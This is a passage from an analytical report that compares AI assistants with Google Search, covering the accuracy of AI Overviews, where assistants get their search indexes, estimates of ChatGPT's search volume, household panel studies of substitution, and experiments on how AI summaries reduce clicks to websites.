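| Oumi, February | 4,326 hard factual questions with short answers | 91% correct | 67% of claims |
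| Xu and colleagues, March and April | 55,393 trending searches | Not measured | 89% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September | 3,611 health questions | 54% of the points for accuracy | 57% of statements that had a citation |

Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, ran its test at the request of *The New York Times*. It had run the same questions in October 2025, before Google upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the *Times* article, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the two tests. But the share of correct answers with claims that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, which made the answers harder to check. The share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40% (0.91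 × 0.44).

Google objected that the questions contain errors and don't resemble real searches. The second objection is fair, since OpenAI wrote the questions to be difficult, and everyday questions are probably easier. The test is still useful for comparing successive versions of Google's system. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 without search was wrong 28% of the time, so search seems to remove a large share of the model's errors, assuming the two sets of questions were about equally hard.

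The three support figures differ partly because the tests used different standards. Oumi compared each claim with the passage Google linked to, while Xu and colleagues checked the text of the cited pages. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of claims and did not mention another 7.0%.

Health answers did worst. Agnoli and colleagues graded them against lists of points that physicians had written for each question. The answers earned 22% of the points for completeness. When the physicians had named a false or dangerous statement to avoid, 22% of answers included it. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the answer said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. AI Overviews cited no sources in about 18% of answers to high-risk questions, compared with 6% for low-risk ones.

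The physicians' lists came from a test for medical chatbots, and many of the questions were much longer than a normal search. Agnoli and colleagues also did not grade the ordinary search results the same way, so their test can't show whether a patient would have done better by clicking links.

In a small test, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than both the search engines and the AI summaries above search results.

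AI summaries seem to be less accurate on yes-or-no questions when the correct answer is no. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) reports that Chinese AI overviews were right more than 82% of the time when the answer was yes and less than 60% of the time when it was no. A likely reason is that pages repeating a rumor are easier to find than pages denying it.

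A search engine can also return bad pages, but it shows users where each page came from before they read it. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him the best hot dog eater among technology journalists, based on a contest he had made up. A day later, Google's AI repeated the ranking as fact. In a list of links, the claim would have appeared under the address of Germain's own website.

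### Who supplies the index

An assistant needs a large, current index of the web to ground its answers, and few companies have one. Assistant makers get access to an index in different ways.

| Assistant | Where its search results come from |
|---|---|
| Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode | Google's own index |
| Microsoft Copilot | Microsoft's Bing |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own index, results scraped from Google, Microsoft and other suppliers |
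| Claude | Brave, a small independent search company, which Anthropic named as a supplier in March 2025 |
| Grok | Its maker, xAI, reports using no outside supplier |

Testimony in the government's search case supports the entries for Google and Microsoft. A US Department of Justice exhibit quotes Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, agreeing that the Gemini app uses Google's index through a system called Fast Search, which returns part of the full ranking. A Microsoft executive said of Copilot that "we're only as good as the data that Bing has."

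ChatGPT's supply of search results is the most complicated. Nick Turley, who runs the product, testified that OpenAI had "significant quality issues" with a supplier other than Google, and that Google turned down its request for a partnership. OpenAI began building its own index in 2023, hoping to answer 80% of queries from it, but was still far from that goal at the time of the 2025 hearing. Turley said that a bit more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on "long-tail" queries, which rarely come up.

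Suppose half of all queries are common and half are rare, and OpenAI's index can answer 95% of the common ones and 40% of the rare ones. It then answers 67.5% overall. Perfecting the common half would add only 2.5 points. To reach 80% while still answering 95% of common queries, OpenAI would have to answer 65% of the rare ones, which means crawling and ranking a vast number of pages that hardly anyone will ever ask for.

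OpenAI has since made progress on its own search index. Rudzki found in *ChatGPT built its own search index* that between May and July 2026, the data ChatGPT sent to users' browsers named the source of each search result. One source was Labrador, OpenAI's own index, which has separate sections for news, shopping, medicine and other subjects. The others were services that automatically copy results from search results pages. In August, OpenAI was testing a preference for its own shopping index in 8% of chats. Rudzki works for Peec AI, which sells monitoring of AI search and so benefits if companies worry about ChatGPT's index. But OpenAI also said in November that it uses both its own technology and outside sources.

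A colleague of Rudzki's showed that ChatGPT still relied on Google. He chose a website that got no visitors from search and asked ChatGPT about it on certain days. On those days, Google's tool for tracking a site's search traffic recorded a spike. Some of the queries Google counts may therefore come from assistants rather than people, which is a reason to apply the gateway test as well as the use test.

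Smaller companies buy search results too. Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI has used SerpApi, a firm that scrapes Google, and that Meta, Apple and Perplexity were reportedly customers. According to Sacra's *OpenAI competition threatens SerpApi*, Microsoft closed its older Bing search service for developers in August 2025 and directed them to new products for AI, while Brave sells access to its index at $5 per 1,000 requests. At that price, the three queries ChatGPT runs for each message that uses search would cost about 1.5 cents, which adds up quickly for a free product.

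An assistant's dependence on Google resembles Netscape's dependence on Windows, but Google can hurt its rivals more directly. Navigator needed Windows to run, but Microsoft did not have to supply anything each time someone opened a web page, so it fought mainly over distribution. An assistant needs fresh results for every search. Google can refuse to sell them, as it refused OpenAI, and it has tried to block scrapers, although the court in the search case has since ordered it to share some of its search data with rivals. But OpenAI can move queries from Google's results to its own index one subject at a time without its users having to do anything, whereas Netscape's users could not have replaced Windows without changing their computers.

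## What usage data and field studies show about substitution

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was receiving about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. A few days earlier Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told investors that queries on Google were growing faster than at any time in five years. Both can be true if people start using an assistant and keep searching. Three teams have tested whether they do, using records of the same households' browsing over time.

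### Counting ChatGPT's searches

OpenAI's figure comes from Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, in an interview at a dinner the company hosted in New York. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT's Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google's*, points out that Fry gave no Google figure, time period or region. Fry also described a search in two ways, first as anything a person would once have taken to a search engine, and second, in a remark Schwartz (2026) quotes in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, as any question that sends ChatGPT to the web.

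These definitions don't match. The second excludes requests to define a term, as Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) note in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, and includes some messages that nobody would have typed into Google.

Outside estimates try to count the ChatGPT messages that resemble searches. Stox made one for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, in *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume*. Google handles at least 5 trillion searches a year, or 13.7 billion a day. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, which is 18% of Google's volume, but many of those messages asked for an essay or code. When researchers from OpenAI and Harvard sorted 1.5 million conversations, 24% of use was seeking information and 51.6% was "asking," a wider class that includes requests for advice. Stox instead treated 65% of messages as similar to searches, which gives the 12%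 in the title, because people had long used Google for translations, sums and programming errors too.

seoClarity, another seller of search-marketing tools, also allowed for follow-up messages, since a person may need more than one to do the work of a single search. It multiplied the daily messages by the share that resemble searches, then divided by the number of messages per search task. Its middle case is 2.63 billion × 0.516 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.04 billion searches a day. With low and high assumptions, the result runs from 3% to 8% of Google's volume. seoClarity later settled on about 7.5%.

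Whether an estimate counts app use also matters. In October 2024, Rand Fishkin of the research firm SparkToro made an estimate that covered only websites and treated every prompt as a search. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT's Search Marketing Share vs Google* (2024) gives his result as 4.33% for ChatGPT and 83.54% for Google, in a total that also included YouTube, Bing and several social networks. By this estimate, ChatGPT was about 5% of Google's size.

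| What the count includes | Period | ChatGPT as a share of Google | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt, websites only | October 2024 | 5% | Search Engine Roundtable |
| Every message | July 2025 | 18% | Stox |
| Messages seeking information | July 2025 | 4% | Stox |
| All "asking" messages | July 2025 | 9% | Stox |
| Anything people used to take to Google | July 2025 | 12% | Stox |
| Every recorded message on U.S. household computers | July 2025 | 3.5% | Calculated from Shi and colleagues |
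| Questions that send ChatGPT to the web | November 2026 | about 20% | OpenAI, in Schwartz |

The 3.5% in the table is the ratio of 215,350 ChatGPT messages in one month to an average of 6.2 million Google queries a month in the same panel. Stox counted every message worldwide in the same month and found 18%. The panel's figure is probably so much lower because the panel misses phones and office computers, and perhaps some messages.

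Another method compares how many visits ChatGPT and Google send to websites. In Peec AI's *The real search engine market share of ChatGPT*, ChatGPT sent 24 visits for every 4,135 from Google. To convert visits into searches, Peec AI had to guess how often people click. If 40% of Google searches and 5% of ChatGPT searches lead to a click, ChatGPT handles 4.6% as many searches as Google. If only 2% of ChatGPT searches do, the figure is 12%. The estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's click rate, which few people outside OpenAI can observe.

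OpenAI's own figure is hard to reconcile with these estimates, even allowing for growth. A fifth of 13.7 billion is 2.7 billion searches a day, more than all the messages ChatGPT received daily in July 2025. ChatGPT has since grown from about 700 million weekly users to 1.2 billion. If each user sends as many messages as before, the total is now about 4.3 billion a day, and nearly two-thirds of them would have to trigger a web search to reach 2.7 billion. In the chat histories that Amani and colleagues collected, only 6.1% of replies involved a web search, though the share was rising.

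The gap narrows if OpenAI counts each query that ChatGPT sends. ChatGPT sends about three whenever it searches, so roughly a fifth of messages would need to trigger a search. Fry may also have meant a smaller Google figure, such as searches in one region.

All of these companies have a commercial interest in the number. OpenAI has begun to sell advertising, and advertisers pay for a large audience of people looking for things. Ahrefs and seoClarity help companies appear in Google's results, and seoClarity also sells a product for tracking AI answers. They benefit if assistants are growing but still small, because their customers then need to follow both Google and the assistants. Peec AI sells monitoring of AI search and would gain from a high estimate, so its low estimate is somewhat more credible.

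### Google's growth and the people who use both

Ehsan quotes Pichai as saying that the year-over-year growth rate of queries is "the highest it's been in the last five years." Pichai was speaking to investors worried about assistants, and a growth rate without a total is hard to check. The rate may also include follow-up questions that people type into AI Mode and some of the queries that assistants send to Google. Even so, it is strong evidence against a collapse in the use of Google Search, because a company losing large numbers of users would be unlikely to report faster growth.

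Visitor counts also suggest that people use AI assistants in addition to search. According to Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic, about 95% of ChatGPT's users also visit Google. Stan Ventures' *ChatGPT Isn't Replacing Google Search* reports that the share of Google's users who visited ChatGPT rose from 1.6% in January 2023 to about 14% by February 2026. Together, the 95% and 14% figures put ChatGPT's audience at about 15% of Google's (0.14 ÷ 0.95). But a person who visits Google once a month counts the same as one who visits every hour, so the overlap can stay at 95% while searches per person fall.

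Datos, which belongs to the marketing software company Semrush, measures browsing on desktop computers. *The State of Search in 2025*, the marketing agency Anicca's notes on the Datos report for the last quarter of 2025, puts Google's share of the search market above 90% and the growth of AI tools at about 50%. If that market includes only search engines, Google's share is weak evidence about assistants, because Google could keep 90% of the market even as it shrank.

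Semrush compared ChatGPT prompts with ordinary search terms. Search Engine Land reports that 65% to 85% of prompts in Semrush's U.S. data from October 2024 to February 2026 matched no standard search keyword. The share that did match probably understates how many prompts replace a search, because people describe the same need to an assistant in many more words.

### How the household studies work

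All three studies use a panel run by the research company Comscore, which records the web addresses that household computers in the United States request. The records include the text of many Google searches but not the messages people send to an assistant. Researchers can therefore see when a household opened ChatGPT and how often it searched on Google that week.

To separate an assistant's effect on searching from the effects of holidays, school terms and the news, the researchers compare households that have adopted an assistant with households that will adopt one later. Suppose households that adopt in March go from 30 searches a week to 27 by August, while households that will adopt in November go from 32 to 35 over the same months. The first group's searches fell by 3 and the second's rose by 3, so the estimated effect is a fall of 6 searches a week. This method, called difference-in-differences,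 assumes that both groups' searches would have changed by the same amount if neither had adopted.

All three studies define adoption in nearly the same way, as the first of three consecutive weeks in which the household uses an assistant. This excludes households that tried one only once.

### 2022 to 2023: five months without a change

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, studied 2,041 households that adopted ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard (now Gemini) between December 2022 and December 2023. They adjusted for each household's visits to email, shopping and news sites, to avoid mistaking a busy month online for an effect of the assistant.

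Before adoption, the households averaged about 33 searches a week. In the first three weeks afterwards they made about 18 more, partly because a household has to be at its computer to meet the definition of adoption. From week 3 to week 19 there was no detectable change. From week 20 on, they made 7.1 fewer searches a week, a fall of 21.7%. Padilla and colleagues think people needed the intervening months to learn which questions an assistant could handle.

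The size of the fall is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 43%. The average also comes from a very uneven group, with a median of only 9 searches a week, so a few heavy searchers have a large influence on the result.

Because the records include the text of searches, the study could also separate them by type.

| Type of search | Weekly average before adoption | Change from week 20 | Change in percent |
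|---|---|---|---|
| All searches | 32.7 | −7.1 | −22% |
| Containing a question word, such as "how" | 3.8 | −1.3 | −33% |
| Long | 6.6 | −2.5 | −37% |
| One or two words | 5.0 | −1.5 | −29% |
| A website's name with other words | 1.5 | −0.4 | −27% |
| A website's name alone | 0.8 | −0.2 | −30% |

The drop in the last row, for navigational searches (searches for a website's name), is about as large in percentage terms as the others, but it is the only one statistically indistinguishable from zero. These searches are so rare that the study could not have detected even a substantial fall. Padilla and colleagues conclude that they did not decline, which makes sense because assistants at the time gave no links. *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, in UCLA Anderson Review, published by the business school where two of the researchers teach, reports the same. There is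 good evidence that people moved their questions to assistants, but only weak evidence that they kept searching for websites by name as often as before.

The results for education websites raise a doubt about the main figure. Among households that used such sites, page requests fell by 152 a week from an average of 170. Requests to learning management systems, where teachers post assignments, fell by 37%, although an assistant doesn't replace those posts. Households that adopted early in 2023 reached week 20 in summer, and students were among the first to use ChatGPT. Part of the fall in searching may therefore be due to the end of the school year, which the comparison corrects for only if later adopters included as many students. However, Padilla and colleagues found statistically similar results when they left out the earliest adopters.

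### 2023 to 2024: a short-lived rise

In *Beyond Search*, a preliminary draft, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,394 people who adopted AI assistants between August 2023 and January 2024. Their traditional searches jumped around the time of adoption and then gradually declined, while the number of different websites they visited stayed higher. People also searched more in weeks when they used assistants more. Going from no assistant visits to one was associated with about 6.6 more searches.

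Gholami and colleagues suggest that assistants can complement search, but their result may not contradict the earlier study. They followed people for only 12 weeks after adoption, and the fall that Padilla and colleagues found began in week 20. Over the weeks both studies cover, their results look much alike. The draft's estimates also became very imprecise after week 8, and its method uses earlier adopters as comparisons for later ones, which can distort the result when the effect grows with time.

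People tend to search more in weeks when they use AI assistants more because they have more questions in those weeks, such as when they are choosing a school or planning a move, and take them to both tools. Gholami and colleagues give this explanation and treat the relationship as descriptive, not causal.

Their draft also includes newer data that Comscore cannot provide. Starting in May 2025, they paid volunteers to install software that records everything on the pages the volunteers visit in Chrome, including conversations with assistants. Among the first 308 participants, people who used assistants did so in only about 8% of their browsing sessions, and they rarely used an assistant in a session without also using a search engine. Participants sought information in two-thirds of the conversations and asked the assistant to create something in about a third. When seeking information, they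 asked for an explanation about 60% of the time and for a simple fact only 4.3% of the time. These percentages may not hold for the wider population, because all the participants used Windows and shopped online, and most were recruited through Facebook advertisements.

### 2024 to 2025: after ChatGPT could search

When the earlier households adopted, assistants mostly answered from their training data. OpenAI gave ChatGPT web search to paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, to free users with an account on December 16, and to everyone else on February 5, 2025. Shi and colleagues used Comscore records from October 2024 through July 2025, which cover all three dates. The November 12, 2026 version of their paper has different main estimates from the version the press first reported on.

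The first part of the study resembles Padilla's. It follows 1,008 adopting households that made about 35 searches a week before adopting. Searches rose by 8.8 a week in the first four weeks, were 5.7 lower in weeks 4 to 19, and were 13.8 lower in weeks 20 to 30, a fall of 39%. The confidence interval for that fall is again wide, roughly 13% to 65%. The estimate for the last period comes only from the 366 households that adopted before February 5, because later adopters had not been in the data long enough.

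Households that adopted after everyone had access to ChatGPT's web search cut back on searches sooner. In weeks 4 to 19 they made 14.8 fewer searches a week, while earlier adopters had barely changed. This suggests that people learned to rely on the assistant faster once it could look things up. But the difference shrinks by nearly half, and is no longer clearly distinguishable from zero, when the later group includes only the 54 households observed through week 19. Many of the later adopters' observations also fall in spring and summer, so school holidays may also have contributed.

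Because households choose when to adopt, the second part of the study uses a change whose timing they didn't control. On February 5, the 945 households that had been using ChatGPT without an account all gained web search. Shi and colleagues compared them with 429 households that had used Gemini but not ChatGPT. Over the next 25 weeks, ChatGPT use rose and the estimated change in conventional searches was zero, though the data can't rule out a rise or fall of three or four searches a week.

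The average combined two different responses. Households that had made 18.5 or fewer searches a week before the change cut them by 3.7 a week, or 35.8%. Heavier searchers made slightly more, but that rise could easily be chance. Shi and colleagues suggest that heavier searchers more often wanted things only a website can provide, such as a video or a Reddit discussion. Before the change, a larger share of their visits from search did go to social media. But the study's estimates of which websites lost visits afterwards depend heavily on the statistical method, and under the alternative method none of the overall changes is distinguishable from zero.

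The result for light searchers has held up better, with the alternative method giving a fall of 2.8 searches a week instead of 3.7. But the fall is hard to reconcile with the growth in ChatGPT use, which was only 0.11 sessions a week. The larger estimate implies about 34 lost searches for each additional session. Some of those searches may have moved into conversations people were already having, which could now draw on the web. The records also capture use without an account poorly. Shi and colleagues call their statistical inference exploratory because they chose the method and the way of splitting households after comparing alternatives.

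The study's 39% figure also describes what happens around the time a household starts using ChatGPT regularly, while the zero describes what happens when occasional ChatGPT users gain one new feature. If the Gemini households were also replacing searches with Gemini during those months, the comparison would not show an equal fall in searches among the ChatGPT households.

### Visits that ChatGPT sends to websites

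Shi and colleagues also found that a visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never clicked through from it to another site, compared with 9.6% of those that used Google. ChatGPT's referral rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7% as more people gained access to its web search, but it stayed far below Google's.

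The two rates use different units. A ChatGPT session can hold many messages, and each message is another chance to click. This should favor ChatGPT, and in July 2025 only 1.3% of individual messages led to a visit. But many sessions, such as a request to shorten a letter, have nothing to do with finding a website. Shi and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing sessions that took place amid similar browsing, and the gap hardly changed. They could not read the messages, though, so they could not compare the same question on ChatGPT and Google.

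ChatGPT also refers people to different kinds of sites than Google does. Ad-supported sites received a share of its referrals 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's, and social media's share was 15.7 points smaller. Reference sites, academic publishers and software tools received larger shares. People seem to leave ChatGPT mainly to check a source or use a tool. Clicks came most often when the surrounding browsing involved software development (13.6% of sessions) or academic research (12.9%).

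In February 2026 Stox found a much larger gap in total visits. Google sent about 190 times as many visitors as ChatGPT did to 76,000 websites that use Ahrefs's analytics. The ratio reflects both ChatGPT's lower volume and its users' lower rate of clicking.

### Who adopts, on which device, and when

People don't take up an assistant at random moments. A woman who starts looking for a new job in January might go from 30 searches a week to 50, then begin using ChatGPT a week later to write applications. When she finds a job in June, her searches fall back to 30. A study that compares her searches with the week before she adopted ChatGPT would show a 40% fall, even if ChatGPT had not replaced any searches. All three studies found that searches jumped at first, which would happen here if her job hunt was still picking up when she adopted ChatGPT.

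Comparing early adopters with later ones corrects for changing needs only if both groups' needs were changing in the same way over the same weeks. In the two longer studies, the groups' searches followed similar paths before adoption, which makes a difference in needs less likely but doesn't rule it out. Padilla and colleagues also found a five-month delay before searching fell. They argue that any hidden cause would have to leave searching unchanged for months and then reduce it sharply. A school year or a long project could do that, but most short-lived needs could not.

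The Comscore estimates also leave out phones. Someone who stops searching on her laptop may have moved her questions to the ChatGPT app, which would be substitution attributed to the wrong device, or she may be searching on Google from her phone, which would not be substitution. Phones become more important for assistant use each year, but nobody has published a comparable study of them.

All the estimates are dated. The first group of adopters used assistants that had no web access and often made things up. The most recent data end in July 2025, when ChatGPT had a little over half its present users and OpenAI's models were far weaker. Better assistants should replace more searches, but later adopters may be less enthusiastic than the first ones, and Google now puts generated answers in its own results, which gives people less reason to leave. UCLA Anderson Review concludes that the 2023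 findings hold "even stronger" now. The estimated fall grew from 22% to 39%, which fits that conclusion, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the effect may not have changed.

### Where the studies agree

Side by side, the three estimates of what happens after adoption have the same shape.

| Study | When households adopted | First weeks | Up to week 19 | From week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
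| Padilla and colleagues | December 2022 to December 2023 | +56% | No detectable change | −22% |
| Gholami and colleagues | August 2023 to January 2024 | Short-lived rise | Gradual, imprecise decline (to week 12) | Not measured |
| Shi and colleagues | Late October 2024 to July 2025 | +25% | −16% | −39% |

People who begin using an assistant regularly search more at first, but after about five months they search less than similar people who have not yet begun. The later fall appears in two separate groups of households, observed more than a year apart. Its size is much less certain, as is how much of it the assistants caused. The best estimate for regular users is a fall of 20 to 40 percent, but the data are also compatible with a much smaller one.

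Even the larger figure, a 39% cut in searches, is compatible with Google's growth. In Shi and colleagues' data, at most 7.9% of active households used ChatGPT in a month. If all of them cut their searches by 39%, and they had searched about as much as everyone else, total searches would fall by only about 3%. If the 14% of Google's visitors who also visited ChatGPT by early 2026 made the same cut, the loss would be about 5.5%. Either loss would be spread over several years in which Google's queries grew every year. Google could therefore report record growth while losing a large part of the searches of people who use assistants regularly. The loss would show in the totals only if regular use spread to far more of Google's users.

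By the use test, Google has kept its users but probably loses some of their searches. The evidence on the gateway test, which is about where people start, is much weaker. Gholami and colleagues looked at 2025 sessions in which someone moved between a search engine and an assistant and never went back. Of those sessions, 60% started with the search engine and 40% with the assistant. The sample is small, covers only people on Windows computers, and leaves out anyone who opened the ChatGPT app on a phone and never used a search engine.

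## How Google built the new interface into search, and what it did to websites

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Google had also built large language models, but it offered the public no conversational product. Within four months it released one, Bard, on a separate website. Search itself hardly changed until May 2024, when Google began showing generated summaries to everyone in the United States. That was about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release, roughly as long as Microsoft took after Navigator's release to produce the first widely used version of Internet Explorer.

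### From a separate chatbot to one search box

| Date | What Google did |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain |
| May 2023 | Began testing generated answers in Search with people who signed up |
| February 2024 | Renamed Bard Gemini and gave it a phone app |
| May 2024 | Put AI Overviews on the normal U.S. results page |
| August 2024 | Added Britain, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil |
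| Early 2025 | Began showing AI Overviews in the European Union |
| May 2025 | Opened AI Mode to everyone in the United States |
| October 2025 | Expanded AI Mode to most of the world |
| May 2026 | Joined AI Overviews and AI Mode in one search experience |

An AI Overview is a short summary above the usual links. AI Mode replaces the page of links with a conversation, and until 2026 people had to choose it. Battelle (2026), in *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?*, writes that since Google merged AI Mode into ordinary search, people type longer and vaguer questions into the search box because they expect AI Mode to handle them.

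Google does not send every search there. In June 2026, after signs that Chrome would do so, a Google vice president said this was an error and that Google had no such plan, Search Engine Roundtable reported. But ordinary users have no setting to turn off the AI features, according to PPC Land, a search advertising trade site. They get the summaries with Search, much as Windows users got Internet Explorer with Windows.

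### How many people use it

*Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) reported in July that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users and that the Gemini app had 950 million. AI Mode's share of searches is more informative than its monthly user count, and *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) gives that share as 6.8% in Similarweb's data for October 2026. If that share held worldwide, AI Mode would answer about 28 billion of Google's roughly 417 billion searches a month, or nearly one a day for each of a billion users.

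Prompts per AI Mode session have also more than doubled since January. If Similarweb counts each prompt as a search, AI Mode's share could have roughly doubled without any new users.

Estimates of the share of searches that show AI Overviews range from 15% to 67%, mostly because they cover different dates and queries. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites Similarweb's figures for the United States, which rose from 15% in mid-2025 to 43% a year later. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found 18% among 900 Americans during one month of 2025, close to Similarweb's figure for that year. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) found about 41% in January and February 2026. The 67% comes from a study that ran a chosen list of queries, which may not resemble what people type.

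Gemini has also been gaining on ChatGPT. Its app's daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 70% between July 2025 and November 2026. If ChatGPT began with five times Gemini's audience, those growth rates would raise Gemini's share of their combined audience from 17% to 26%. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are still a larger audience than AI Mode's billion monthly users, so Battelle goes too far when he counts AI Mode as an assistant too and concludes that Google overtook OpenAI almost overnight.

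Distribution surely helped Google. Gemini comes preinstalled on Android phones, and AI Mode sits behind a search box that people already use. But nobody has measured how much of Gemini's growth came from distribution rather than better products. Google released several new models during the same year, and Pichai reported that the number of people making videos in the Gemini app each day rose 40% after a new video tool came out in May. Preinstallation helped Internet Explorer mainly among people who knew little about browsers, while many of the people Gemini has to win over have already chosen ChatGPT.

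### Two weeks without AI Overviews

Google shows overviews more often on some kinds of search than on others, so comparing searches with and without them can be misleading. Agarwal and Sen avoided this problem by removing overviews at random. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and had them install a Chrome extension. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show regular activity. The 1,065 who qualified took part for two weeks each in January and February 2026.

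The extension assigned each person to one of three groups. For 396 people, Google looked as usual. For 374, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode for every search. In the first two groups, more than 95% noticed no change or were unsure.

| Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search, where Google had an overview to show | 0.37 | 0.62 |
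| Such searches that ended without a click to a website | 73% | 54% |
| Clicks to websites per search, where Google had none | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Clicks to websites per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Searches per person in two weeks | 98 | 93 |
| Satisfaction with Google Search, out of 5 | About 4 | About 4 |

The first two rows come from a June 2026 revision, which PPC Land summarizes, and the others from the April draft. Clicks to websites fell by 39.8% when an overview appeared, and by about a fifth across all searches. When Google had no overview to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

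The loss came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. The study found a clear loss for informational searches, which made up 71% of the sample, but no reliable effect for navigational and transactional searches, though it had fewer of those. This fits the idea that an overview can more easily replace a page that explains something than a page where people book train tickets.

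Google has argued that the remaining clicks are higher quality. Agarwal and Sen checked how often people went straight back to the results, how often they left within ten seconds and how long they stayed. None of these differed between the groups, so the visits that overviews prevented seem to have been about as engaged as the rest.

The experiment can't rule out Google's claim that its AI features lead people to search more. The difference of five searches per person has a standard error of 8.6, so the overviews could have added as many as 22 searches per person or removed as many as 12.

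The satisfaction survey may miss some of the summaries' value. People who don't notice that a feature has gone are unlikely to complain, and respondents may not consider a minute saved on one search when answering a general question about Google. The results are still evidence against the idea that most people strongly value the summaries. The experiment also ran only on desktop computers, and the effect on phones may differ.

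### A week of nothing but AI Mode

The people Agarwal and Sen sent to AI Mode clicked even less, about 0.36 times per search, and rated their satisfaction about 1.1 points lower than the control group did. But many of them uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed probably minded AI Mode least.

Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason and three colleagues tested AI Mode in a preregistered field experiment with 1,100 people, which the marketer Ethan Lazuk summarizes in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. Removing AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to an outside website, by 8.8 percentage points. Giving people only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. News sites, Reddit and Wikipedia received fewer clicks.

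The participants with only AI Mode spent longer on each search session but had fewer sessions. They trusted the results less, felt less in control and complained that it was hard to reach particular websites. Their use of rival search engines, such as Bing and DuckDuckGo, rose by 11.2 percentage points.

Google's control of the search box therefore has limits. If the company forces a new interface on people who want links, some will leave, because switching is easy. Connecting AI Mode to the ordinary results page is safer than replacing that page.

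The experiment probably makes AI Mode look worse than it is for people who choose it, because it sent every search there, including searches for a website's name. It also did so for only one week (Dobler 2026, *Studie*), while the households in the ChatGPT studies took about five months to change how much they searched. With more time, people might like AI Mode more, but they might also click even less.

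### Wikipedia, Reddit and the news

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses Wikipedia's published monthly counts of each article's visits from search engines to compare about 500,000 articles in English with the same articles in German. American readers began seeing AI Overviews in May 2024, while most readers of German did not see them until 2025.

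| Edition | Monthly search visits per article, December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English articles kept 84.3% of their search visits and German articles kept 89.2%. Dividing the first by the second gives 94.5%, so English visits were about 5.5% lower than they would otherwise have been. A comparison with French articles gives 4.8%. The loss is roughly 100 million visits a month.

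Comparing only English Wikipedia's traffic before and after the launch would have made the effect of AI Overviews look nearly three times as large. An earlier estimate from the same project was about 15%, and *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) still cites it. The new figure may be too low for people who saw an overview, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's visits come from the United States and Google showed overviews on a small part of searches in 2024. It could also be too high if English speakers turned to ChatGPT faster that year than German and French speakers did.

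Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities, seems to have gained from AI Overviews. Google's rules keep sexually explicit communities out of the overviews but not out of ordinary results, so Zhang, Cui and Zhang could compare them with the rest. After the overviews spread abroad in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12% relative to the explicit ones. The gain was more than twice as large in communities devoted to opinions and personal experience as in those devoted to facts. A summary can supply a date or a definition, but someone who wants to know what it's like to live in Paris may still want to read the discussion.

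The extra gain for those communities largely disappeared once AI Mode arrived and people could ask follow-up questions. Reddit is also unusual because it has a data-sharing agreement with Google, whose overviews cite it very often. The study also counted comments rather than visits.

Figures from news and magazine publishers look worse, but most are before-and-after comparisons like the one that exaggerated Wikipedia's loss. AllMind AI's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted* summarizes data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers. Referrals from Google Search fell 34% between 2024 and 2025, and small publishers lost far more than large ones, but publishers' total traffic fell only 6%. Xu and colleagues cite a median fall of 10% for premium publishers in mid-2025. According to Digiday, the trade body for British magazines told the country's competition authority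 that many titles' click-through rates had fallen 10% to 25% in a year even where their rankings held steady. The trade body was arguing for regulation and gathered the evidence from its own members.

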